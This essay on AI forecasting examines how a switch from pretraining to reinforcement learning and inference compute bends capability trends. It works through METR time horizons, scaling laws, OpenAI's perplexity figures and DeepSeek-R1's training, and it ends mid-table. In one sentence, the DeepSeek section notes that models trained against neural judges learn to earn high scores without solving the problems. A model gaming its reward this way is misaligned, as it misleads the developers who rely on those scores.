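# Shifts in the Dominant Driver of AI Progress and What They Do to Trend Extrapolation

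## What extrapolation assumes and what counts as a driver

Forecasters estimate how capable AI systems will be at a later date by surveying experts, running prediction markets, modeling the growth of computing power, or extending a measured trend. Extending a trend requires the least theory. The forecaster plots a measure of capability against the date, fits a line, and reads off its value at a later date. Until about 2023, most gains in capability came from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text. From 2024, the largest part came from reinforcement learning on reasoning and from longer computation when answering. A line fitted to data from before this change may or may not predict capability after it.

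Suppose a measure of capability reads 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in years 0 to 4. On an ordinary graph these points curve upward, and a curve is hard to extend by eye, so forecasters plot the logarithm instead. In base 2 the readings become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a straight line that climbs by one doubling a year. Extended to year 8, the line reaches 8, which gives a forecast of 2 to the power of 8, or 256. Small errors in the slope grow into large errors in the forecast. If the measure gained only 0.9 doublings a year after year 4, it would reach about 194.

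In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast she had made that January. She had predicted the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best model could complete about half the time. It was then about 5 hours. The growth rate from 2019 to 2025, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and guessed 24. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours. That is still below her guess, and the uncertainty range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one measurement refutes neither the trend nor her guess. She nonetheless judged her software forecasts much too conservative, ten months before the date they were for.

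Neither calculation explains why the measure grew. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the usual objection that trend extrapolation "assumes continuity" and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. They also grant that similar methods did reasonably well in neighbouring fields, as with Moore's law. But "continuity" is a loose word here, because the trend holds if whatever produced the past growth carries on, but also if that source gives out and something else replaces it in time.

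### Drivers and switches

A driver is an input or method whose growth accounts for a large part of the gain in capability over a period. A driver switch occurs when a different driver begins to contribute most of the gain. The old driver may stop, slow or continue.

As a first approximation, the slope of the line on the logarithmic graph is the sum of each driver's contribution. Suppose that in the invented series one driver supplied 0.8 of the yearly doubling and everything else supplied 0.2. If the main driver stops after year 4 and nothing replaces it, the measure reaches about 28 in year 8 instead of 256. If an equally strong replacement arrives immediately, the measure still reaches 256, and the change of driver can't be seen in the total. If that replacement arrives a year late, the measure reaches about 147 and stays below the old line permanently.

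Actual drivers do not add up so neatly. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, and long reasoning helps mostly in models trained to reason, so dividing the credit is partly a matter of judgement. A driver also does not have to be an amount of computation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an investigation in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed most of a recent acceleration at the AI company Anthropic to help from AI itself, and none of it to faster growth in training compute.

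Pretraining is training a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and other data. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. This happens trillions of times. The text supplies the correct answers, so no human has to mark them. Developers track the result with base-model log-perplexity, the pretrained model's average error in predicting the next token of data held out of training (lower is better). Because the text covers nearly every subject people write about, the model picks up skills that its developers never aimed for.

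Reinforcement learning on reasoning (RL from here on) is further training of a pretrained model. Developers give the model problems with answers that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. If the answer passes, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely; if it fails, less likely. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord stresses that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, whereas RL gives it one pass-or-fail result after thousands or even millions of tokens. He hypothesizes that RL gains will be large in the areas developers train on and small elsewhere.

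Inference compute is the computation spent each time a model answers. It grows with the length and number of attempts. Increasing it leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the added cost recurs with every use. The amounts can be large. Ord notes that METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites. Inference compute arrived together with RL, because RL trained models to make good use of a long chain of reasoning, so the two are hard to separate in the record.

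Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes switches in much the same way. In a passage Ord quotes, he wrote that every so often "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit" or developers add a new type of scaling.

### Two measures of capability

To see whether a switch in drivers bends the trend, a forecaster needs a measure that covers models from before and after the switch. Single benchmarks do this poorly because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near the maximum on the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, addresses this by estimating one score per model from many benchmarks, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the distance between those two. The scores are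 uncertain, and GPT-4's score of 126.2 has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Epoch fits straight lines to the scores without taking logarithms.

The time horizon is METR's measure, and the one in Cotra's forecast. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer:

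P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. With h at 4 hours and β at 1, the model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks. People often misread it as how long a model works alone. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most paid work, they are self-contained and automatically scored. Performance on a company's own work can be much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates its agents' success rate in October at 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours.

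The measure also has an upper limit. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took humans eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and according to Cotra, the completion times of long tasks are more often guesses. The notice applies only to that suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's next round of evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of press coverage, describes added tasks far longer than the old ones, continued exponential growth on work that a program can check, and weaker performance on tasks that rely heavily on judgement.

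The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

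### Three things "the trend resets" can mean

People who say that a new driver resets the trend may mean any of three things. A level shift is a one-off jump, after which growth returns to its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. A new ceiling is a limit towards which growth flattens, as in the upper half of an S-curve.

In the invented series, a forecaster fits her line in year 4, just before the switch. The three cases affect her forecast differently. In the level-shift case, the new driver multiplies the measure by four, once. In the slope-change case, the measure starts doubling every six months instead of every year. In the ceiling case, growth follows a logistic curve towards a limit of 64.

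| Year | Her line | Level shift | Slope change | New ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 64 | 26 |
| 6 | 64 | 256 | 256 | 37 |
| 7 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 47 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 54 |

After the level shift, her line is too low by a factor of four in every later year. She expects each milestone two years later than it arrives, and the delay never grows because her rate was right. After the slope change, the error doubles each year, from a factor of 2 in year 5 to a factor of 16 in year 8. With the ceiling, her line is too high instead. In year 5 it is too high by a quarter, which measurement noise could easily hide, and by year 8 it is too high almost fivefold.

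In year 6, the measure reaches 256 under both the level shift and the slope change. Suppose the forecaster notices her mistake then and draws a new line through years 4 and 6. Her line is correct if the slope changed, but if the level shifted, it predicts 4,096 for year 8, which is four times too high, because she mistook one jump for a new rate. She needs more data points to tell which happened. Changing the measure partway through a series can also produce a jump that has nothing to do with the models.

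Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that greatly scaling up RL would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. He found that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. That looks more like a modest slope change than a level shift, though the data cover less than a year.

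Ceilings are the hardest of the three to forecast, because the early part of a logistic curve is nearly identical to an exponential. For this reason, METR declines to fit a logistic curve to the time horizon. The data contain no slowdown yet, so tiny differences in the points would produce very different limits. A switch to a new driver can also raise a ceiling. If a new driver takes over when the old one is about to flatten, the total may stay on trend, and then a forecaster who correctly predicted the old driver's limit would be wrong about the total.

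### The switches so far

The dates and scores below come from Epoch's data to August 2026, except for the last row, which is from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

| Release | Model | ECI | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | Product of the years of pretraining growth |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.8 | One of the first two reasoning models, with o1-mini |
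| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | A larger pretraining run, without reasoning training |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | A reasoning model as OpenAI's flagship |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | Start of renewed pretraining gains at OpenAI |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Highest score in Epoch's data to August |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | none in these data | OpenAI's newest large model |

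GPT-4.5 was the best non-reasoning model Epoch had scored, so the old driver, pretraining, was still producing gains. But o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier, had already scored higher, at 142.7, so the frontier had moved to another driver. Epoch's separate trend lines rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. However, Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the reasoning line includes any later gains from pretraining. Those gains may have been substantial in 2026, since the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's own figures as showing little pretraining progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and renewed progress from GPT-5.3 onward.

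A switch in driver may invalidate the old trend, or the trend may have consisted of such switches all along. Ord leans towards the first view, arguing that pretraining and RL differ so deeply that nobody should be surprised if many trends in AI start to break. Evidence for the second comes from METR, which found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025, a span that includes the arrival of o1, much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But the data cover only the first six months after o1 arrived, so the fit is weak evidence about the new period.

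If pretraining produced the trend, the trend lost its basis when pretraining stopped being the dominant driver, and a forecaster has to start again from the limits of RL and inference compute. If the trend instead comes from an industry that keeps finding and paying for new drivers, the exhaustion of any one driver is poor evidence against it. The risk is then that the next driver will come late or work on a narrower range of tasks than the one before.

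## How pretraining drove progress, stalled and resumed

Before 2023, developers could spend heavily on pretraining with some confidence because they could predict part of the result. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and tracked the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters (the adjustable weights inside a model), the amount of training text, and the compute. A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so a developer could fit the line to cheap models and extend it to predict the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it.

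Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and only a little into more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test the rule they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and cost about the same compute. Their formula for the loss is

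L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. E is the irreducible loss, because even a perfect model can't always tell whether a writer will put "sofa" or "couch" next. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

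For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or 1.937. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so if N and D grow by the same factor, ten times more compute multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The last two terms shrink to 0.0565 and 0.1182, and the loss falls to 1.865, a reduction of 0.072. The next two tenfold increases lower it by a further 0.051 and 0.036.

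These numbers are small and get smaller, but the formula predicts loss, and no comparable formula converts loss into what a model can do. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a software vendor's summary of the team's account, OpenAI's researchers thought that small improvements in loss could produce disproportionately large changes in behaviour. If so, gains in capability may not shrink along with gains in loss.

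### The stall after GPT-4

By the end of 2024, larger training runs seemed to be yielding less than developers had hoped. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from that December, describes a year in which the leading companies released small models that did surprisingly well and no large ones that did dramatically better. Google had released no new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then removed the date from its website. Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. OpenAI's run produced Orion, which beat its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. The company released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

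GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier numbered GPT had taken far more compute to train than the one before, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, drafted before the launch, called the model uneventful and left its existing points unchanged. Yet GPT-5 scores 12 points above GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index, about as large a gain in five months as GPT-4.5 had made over GPT-4 in two years. A gain that large from less training compute is hard to explain if pretraining was still the main driver.

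Fast Company's *How OpenAI’s Jerry Tworek found a new way forward*, a profile of the researcher who led the work on o1, gives two of several explanations that circulated for why developers had stopped relying on bigger runs: new training data had become scarce, and further growth in compute had become very expensive. The formula shows why scarce data would hurt. If Chinchilla's developers had had ten times the compute but no more text, all of the extra compute would have gone into parameters, and the loss would have fallen by 0.045 instead of 0.072. Even a much larger model could not have brought the loss below 1.853, because the data term would have stayed the same.

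The reports of disappointment suggest low returns more generally, and Fast Company cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, among those who thought so. Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but this is weak evidence of low returns unless we know how much more compute each step took.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a quite different account, as reported by Understanding AI. It said Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and the model had improved about as much as its size predicted, but Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's output. On this account, the reason was the cost of serving the larger model. To produce each token, the hardware has to read the model's active weights from memory, so a bigger model is slower and more expensive to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output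 tokens for its older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a company can train a small model to do most of what the large one can do, it has little reason to sell the large one.

RL made the small models even more attractive. Early RL took little compute compared with a new pretraining run, and it takes less on a small model because the model has to write out a huge number of attempts. Epoch gave roughly this explanation for GPT-5, saying that OpenAI could get more from additional RL on a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run.

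Forecasts depend heavily on which of these explanations is right. If data ran out or returns collapsed, pretraining would contribute little from then on. If developers stopped scaling pretraining because serving was expensive and RL was cheap, they could resume when hardware improved or RL became more expensive, and a forecast that had ruled out further gains from pretraining would be too low.

### What OpenAI published

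Outsiders had little direct evidence on this until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It graphs the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes that text as a fixed snapshot of company code, held out of training.

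In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity. The calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in the test text, then averages the results. If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, and the log-perplexity is their average, 1.03. Reversing the calculation converts a log-perplexity into a typical probability for the correct token (strictly, a geometric mean), here about 36%. The last column below gives this probability for each published value.

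| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A difference of 0.1 therefore means that the better model assigns about 10% more probability to the correct token. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so over a passage of 100 tokens (a few lines of code), the better model assigns about 22,000 times more probability to the correct passage. These values can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.9 because OpenAI's models were predicting different text.

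Pachocki links the levels to capabilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning, and models below 0.8 had what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He admits that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level. A forecaster therefore could not work out what the models of 2027 can do just by extending the perplexity line to that year.

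The flat stretch that thezvi saw between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lasted almost three years. He adds that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came after GPT-5.2. If he reads the graph correctly, OpenAI had a considerably better base model in February 2025 than the ones it used for most of the rest of that year. The large run had worked in the narrow sense that it lowered the loss. This is evidence for the explanations based on cost and against a hard ceiling. Raschka likewise concludes that pretraining never plateaued but got less attention than RL.

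In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster.

The sevenfold ratio depends heavily on treating a long plateau as normal. At 0.022 a year, the first line falls by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone differ by about 0.08, so the line averages one quick drop with a long plateau. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, at most fifteen months apart, so log-perplexity was then falling by at least 0.06 a year. The fall in 2026 is at most about two and a half times as fast as that, though two rounded values make a poor baseline.

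### Could the plateau or the fall be an artefact?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The correction could matter because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a piece of code into 300 tokens and GPT-4 scores 0.91 on it, for a total error of 273. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 285 tokens, an equally good model would have the same total error but score 0.96. A later model that scored 0.91 with the new tokenizer would be 5% better than GPT-4, but an uncorrected graph would show no improvement.

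So an uncorrected change of tokenizer could hide some progress in the flat years. It could hardly produce the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that companies instead report error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Toby Ord has raised the broader worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi, who reports this, doubts it but doesn't rule it out, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. A small set makes the absolute scores noisy, but it affects the differences between models less, since every model is tested on the same hard passages.

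I would worry more about what the test text consists of.

In *Paloma*, which introduced a benchmark for language-model fit, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) warn against assuming that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others. A developer who puts more code into the training mix will lower the model's perplexity on code without necessarily improving its fit to other text. The date of the codebase snapshot could also matter. If OpenAI took it recently, newer training data would cover more of the software libraries in it. Pachocki partly concedes the point about code. He says that it is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and that he chose OpenAI's codebase because the company relies on that measure most.

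He also lists weaknesses of the measure. Companies use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it misses advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows its floor, the equivalent of E in the Chinchilla formula. As models approach that floor, the curve will flatten even if capability keeps improving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

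Until late November all the numbers came from OpenAI, which was also arguing that the industry should adopt its metric. Microsoft then ran its own MAI-2 Base on the same test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence that OpenAI's test code hadn't leaked into its training data, since a leak would have lowered OpenAI's scores but presumably not Microsoft's. One model's score isn't enough to confirm when the fall began or how steep it was.

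### Why pretraining improved again

Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, a reply to Cotra and Denain on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests more specifically that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and scaled up quickly on compute that had built up in the meantime. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

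If gw is right, the fall is a level shift, because OpenAI can use up a backlog only once. The long-run average fits this reading. Log-perplexity fell from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 by November 2026, or roughly 0.04 a year, which is slower than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So far the fast year has made up for only some of the slow ones. Pachocki thinks a lasting change of slope is possible. After watching OpenAI's models solve one open mathematical problem after another, he can imagine a similarly rapid run of advances in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

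Less than a year of data isn't enough to decide between them, and the forecasts differ widely. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, while at the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to the earlier years, it would take nearly three years. It would also help to know how much of the fall came from using more training compute. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show whether each unit of compute now produces a larger fall than it used to.

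### The elicitation view

Pachocki's essay also gives a reason to doubt that the driver switched at all. In his simplified picture, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or RL to elicit abilities that the model already has. His main example is reasoning models. GPT-4 could already reason productively in writing, and OpenAI then trained its models to do it better. On this view, the RL of 2024 and 2025 elicited abilities that came from pretraining, so pretraining remained the underlying driver.

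The flat years are a good test of this because pretraining, one of the two candidates, barely improved. OpenAI gained about 24 points on Epoch's index between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while its models' log-perplexity, the measure of pretraining, hardly changed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) breaks the index down by company and finds that the doubling of the frontier's growth rate in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025.

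A forecaster in 2023 who knew OpenAI's log-perplexity for every model up to GPT-5.2, and relied on that alone, would have predicted almost no progress. Pachocki accepts part of this, writing that chain-of-thought reasoning leaves perplexity unchanged but still brings "a drastic increase in capabilities".

He could reply that GPT-4's base model had far more ability than anyone had yet drawn out. That may well be true, but without a way to measure unused ability in advance, one can attribute any later gain to it. The pattern of gains doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. But gains should appear where developers apply RL whether it adds new skills or only elicits existing ones. A better experiment, which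 Pachocki's essay doesn't include, would apply the same RL to two base models with different perplexities and compare the gains.

His mathematical example is weaker evidence than it appears. The breakthroughs began when OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, but as thezvi points out, nearly everything about these models improves over time, so the breakthroughs would probably have correlated with perplexity anyway.

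Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. In a crude model, capability is the quality of the base model multiplied by the share of it that later training brings out. If the base is 100 and the share rises from 20% to 40%, capability doubles from 20 to 40. The whole increase comes from later training, even though there would be no capability without the base. So the driver of progress at OpenAI did switch, even if Pachocki is right about where the abilities come from.

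His view still matters for forecasts. If RL only elicits abilities the base model already has, it can't elicit more than 100% of them, so its gains on an unchanged base must eventually run out, and further gains from RL would depend on pretraining. If RL also teaches models things that pretraining did not, it could keep producing gains after the next pretraining stall.

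## How reinforcement learning grew from a small base

Most frontier developers have disclosed little about how they train reasoning models. The main exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers applied RL directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using problems in mathematics, coding and logic. This produced R1-Zero, a forerunner of the R1 model that the company released.

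In each training step, the model got 32 problems and wrote 16 attempts at each, 512 in all. The attempts at a problem differed because the model picked each token partly at random. A program then checked each answer. An attempt earned credit for a correct answer and for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

The algorithm then scored each attempt relative to the others at the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These scores set how strongly training reinforces or discourages each attempt, with a limit on how far one step can move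 the model. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, it scores +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew much longer, and more of them included checking and revising earlier reasoning, although the reward depended only on the answer and the format.

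Reinforcement learning (RL) suits mathematics and code because checking an answer takes almost no time or effort. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* contrasts them with training a robot arm to load a dishwasher, where one attempt can take several minutes, and with video editing, where only expensive human judgement can determine whether a cut is good. The essay adds that RL works best on subjects that pretraining data cover well. A model gets no training signal from a problem it never solves, so the pretrained model has to succeed at least occasionally.

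A program that checks answers is also harder to exploit than a neural network that judges them. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning problems because, over a long RL run, models tend to learn to get high scores from them without solving the problem. It did use neural judges when training the released R1 on general questions, where no program could check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage.

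### What the first runs cost

In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, Ege Erdil estimated that R1's RL phase cost about $1 million. He multiplied roughly 8,000 steps by 65,536 attempts per step, 4,000 tokens per attempt, 37 billion active parameters, and 8 operations per parameter and token to get about 6 × 10^23 operations. Pretraining had taken 3 × 10^24 operations and cost about $5 million, so on this estimate RL added about a fifth to the cost of pretraining.

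DeepSeek hadn't yet published the number of attempts per step, so Erdil took it from the company's earlier work and named it as his biggest uncertainty. DeepSeek later gave the figure as 512, which is 128 times smaller than the one he used. The cost was also lower than he had estimated, but by a much smaller factor. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. At Erdil's price of $2 an hour, that is $200,000. According to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*, the company's own figure for R1 is $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Each attempt evidently cost around 20 times what Erdil had assumed, but the total was still well below his estimate because there were far fewer attempts.

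American companies also started small. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 far outperformed its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, without much more training compute. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise that to hundreds of millions and then billions.

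### Catching up with total compute

A company can multiply a small expense by ten several times before it strains the budget. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025), by Josh You, works out how long reinforcement learning (RL) compute could keep growing this way. OpenAI had briefly shown a graph on which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months before o3. The article argues that the graph must refer to RL compute alone, because an early version of o1 with 10,000 times less compute than o3 already scored about 25% on the AIME math exam. A model with that little total compute would have solved almost none of the problems.

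Total training compute at the frontier was growing only about fourfold a year. Josh You concluded that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably converge with the total by 2026. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the total, and progress might slow.

Suppose RL starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year. The total then grows by a factor of 1.59 every four months, so RL's share is multiplied by 6.3 over the same period. The share reaches 6.3% after four months, 40% after eight, and 100% after ten.

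RL's starting share of compute is uncertain. Erdil's estimate for R1 is about 0.6% of the 10^26 operations that the largest training runs then took, and later GPU-hour figures imply something nearer 0.1%. But starting from 0.1% instead of 1% delays the date when RL compute catches up by only five months. The growth rate matters far more. If RL compute grew tenfold every year instead of every four months, catching up from 1% would take five years. The four-month figure is You's estimate, based on a single pair of models and the gap between their release dates, which may differ from the gap between their training runs.

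Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion that month from a different starting point, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025). He guessed that o3's RL had already used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies had room for perhaps 30 times more. That puts RL's share at about 3%, and at You's rates it would use up that room in seven months. But he thought the shortage of useful training problems was the tighter limit at the time.

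Developers have to build most reinforcement learning problems from scratch. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies that sell them. One product is a working imitation of a commercial website, where a model can practise ordering food or booking a trip. Each costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. For code, an automated pipeline called SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and kept those that tests could check reliably, which left 21,336 problems, or about 5%.

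Public figures on RL's share of training compute in 2026 are patchy and differ widely between companies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model made by scaling RL twentyfold on an unchanged base model. Training after pretraining took more compute than pretraining. Cursor says 85% of the compute for the later Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL. Kourabi and Patel estimate that the Chinese developer Qwen used about 5% as much compute for all later training as for pretraining, and that Google had used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They thought Google's share was still small for Gemini 3.

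Cursor is an unusual case because it builds on base models that others have pretrained, so it uses its own compute for the later stages of training. OpenAI would be the most informative case. Kourabi and Patel write that it used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months all its gains came from later training. They don't say what share of compute that training used. Even an exact share for the final training run would omit most research compute, since Epoch AI finds that final runs account for a small part of what three developers spend on it. So RL has overtaken pretraining at Cursor and apparently had not at Google by early 2026, and outsiders can't tell when, or whether, it did at OpenAI.

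### What a new driver does to the trend

A simple formula shows what such a catch-up would do to a capability trend:

capability = a · ln(pretraining compute) + b · ln(RL compute)

Because of the logarithms, each doubling of an input adds the same number of points. This example uses the illustrative values a = 3 and b = 2 and assumes that total compute grows fourfold a year.

Before the switch, only pretraining compute grows, at fourfold a year. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so capability rises by 3 × 1.386, or about 4 points a year. During the catch-up, RL compute grows tenfold every four months, which is a thousandfold a year. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, so this adds 2 × 6.91, or about 14 points, for a total of 18 a year. Once RL has caught up, both inputs grow fourfold a year and capability rises by 5 × 1.386, or about 7 points. The switch therefore causes a temporary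 spurt, after which capability rises faster than it did before the switch but much more slowly than during the spurt.

The table starts when RL is at 1% of the total and compares the formula with two straight-line forecasts.

| Months since RL began to scale | Formula | Old trend extended | Spurt extended |
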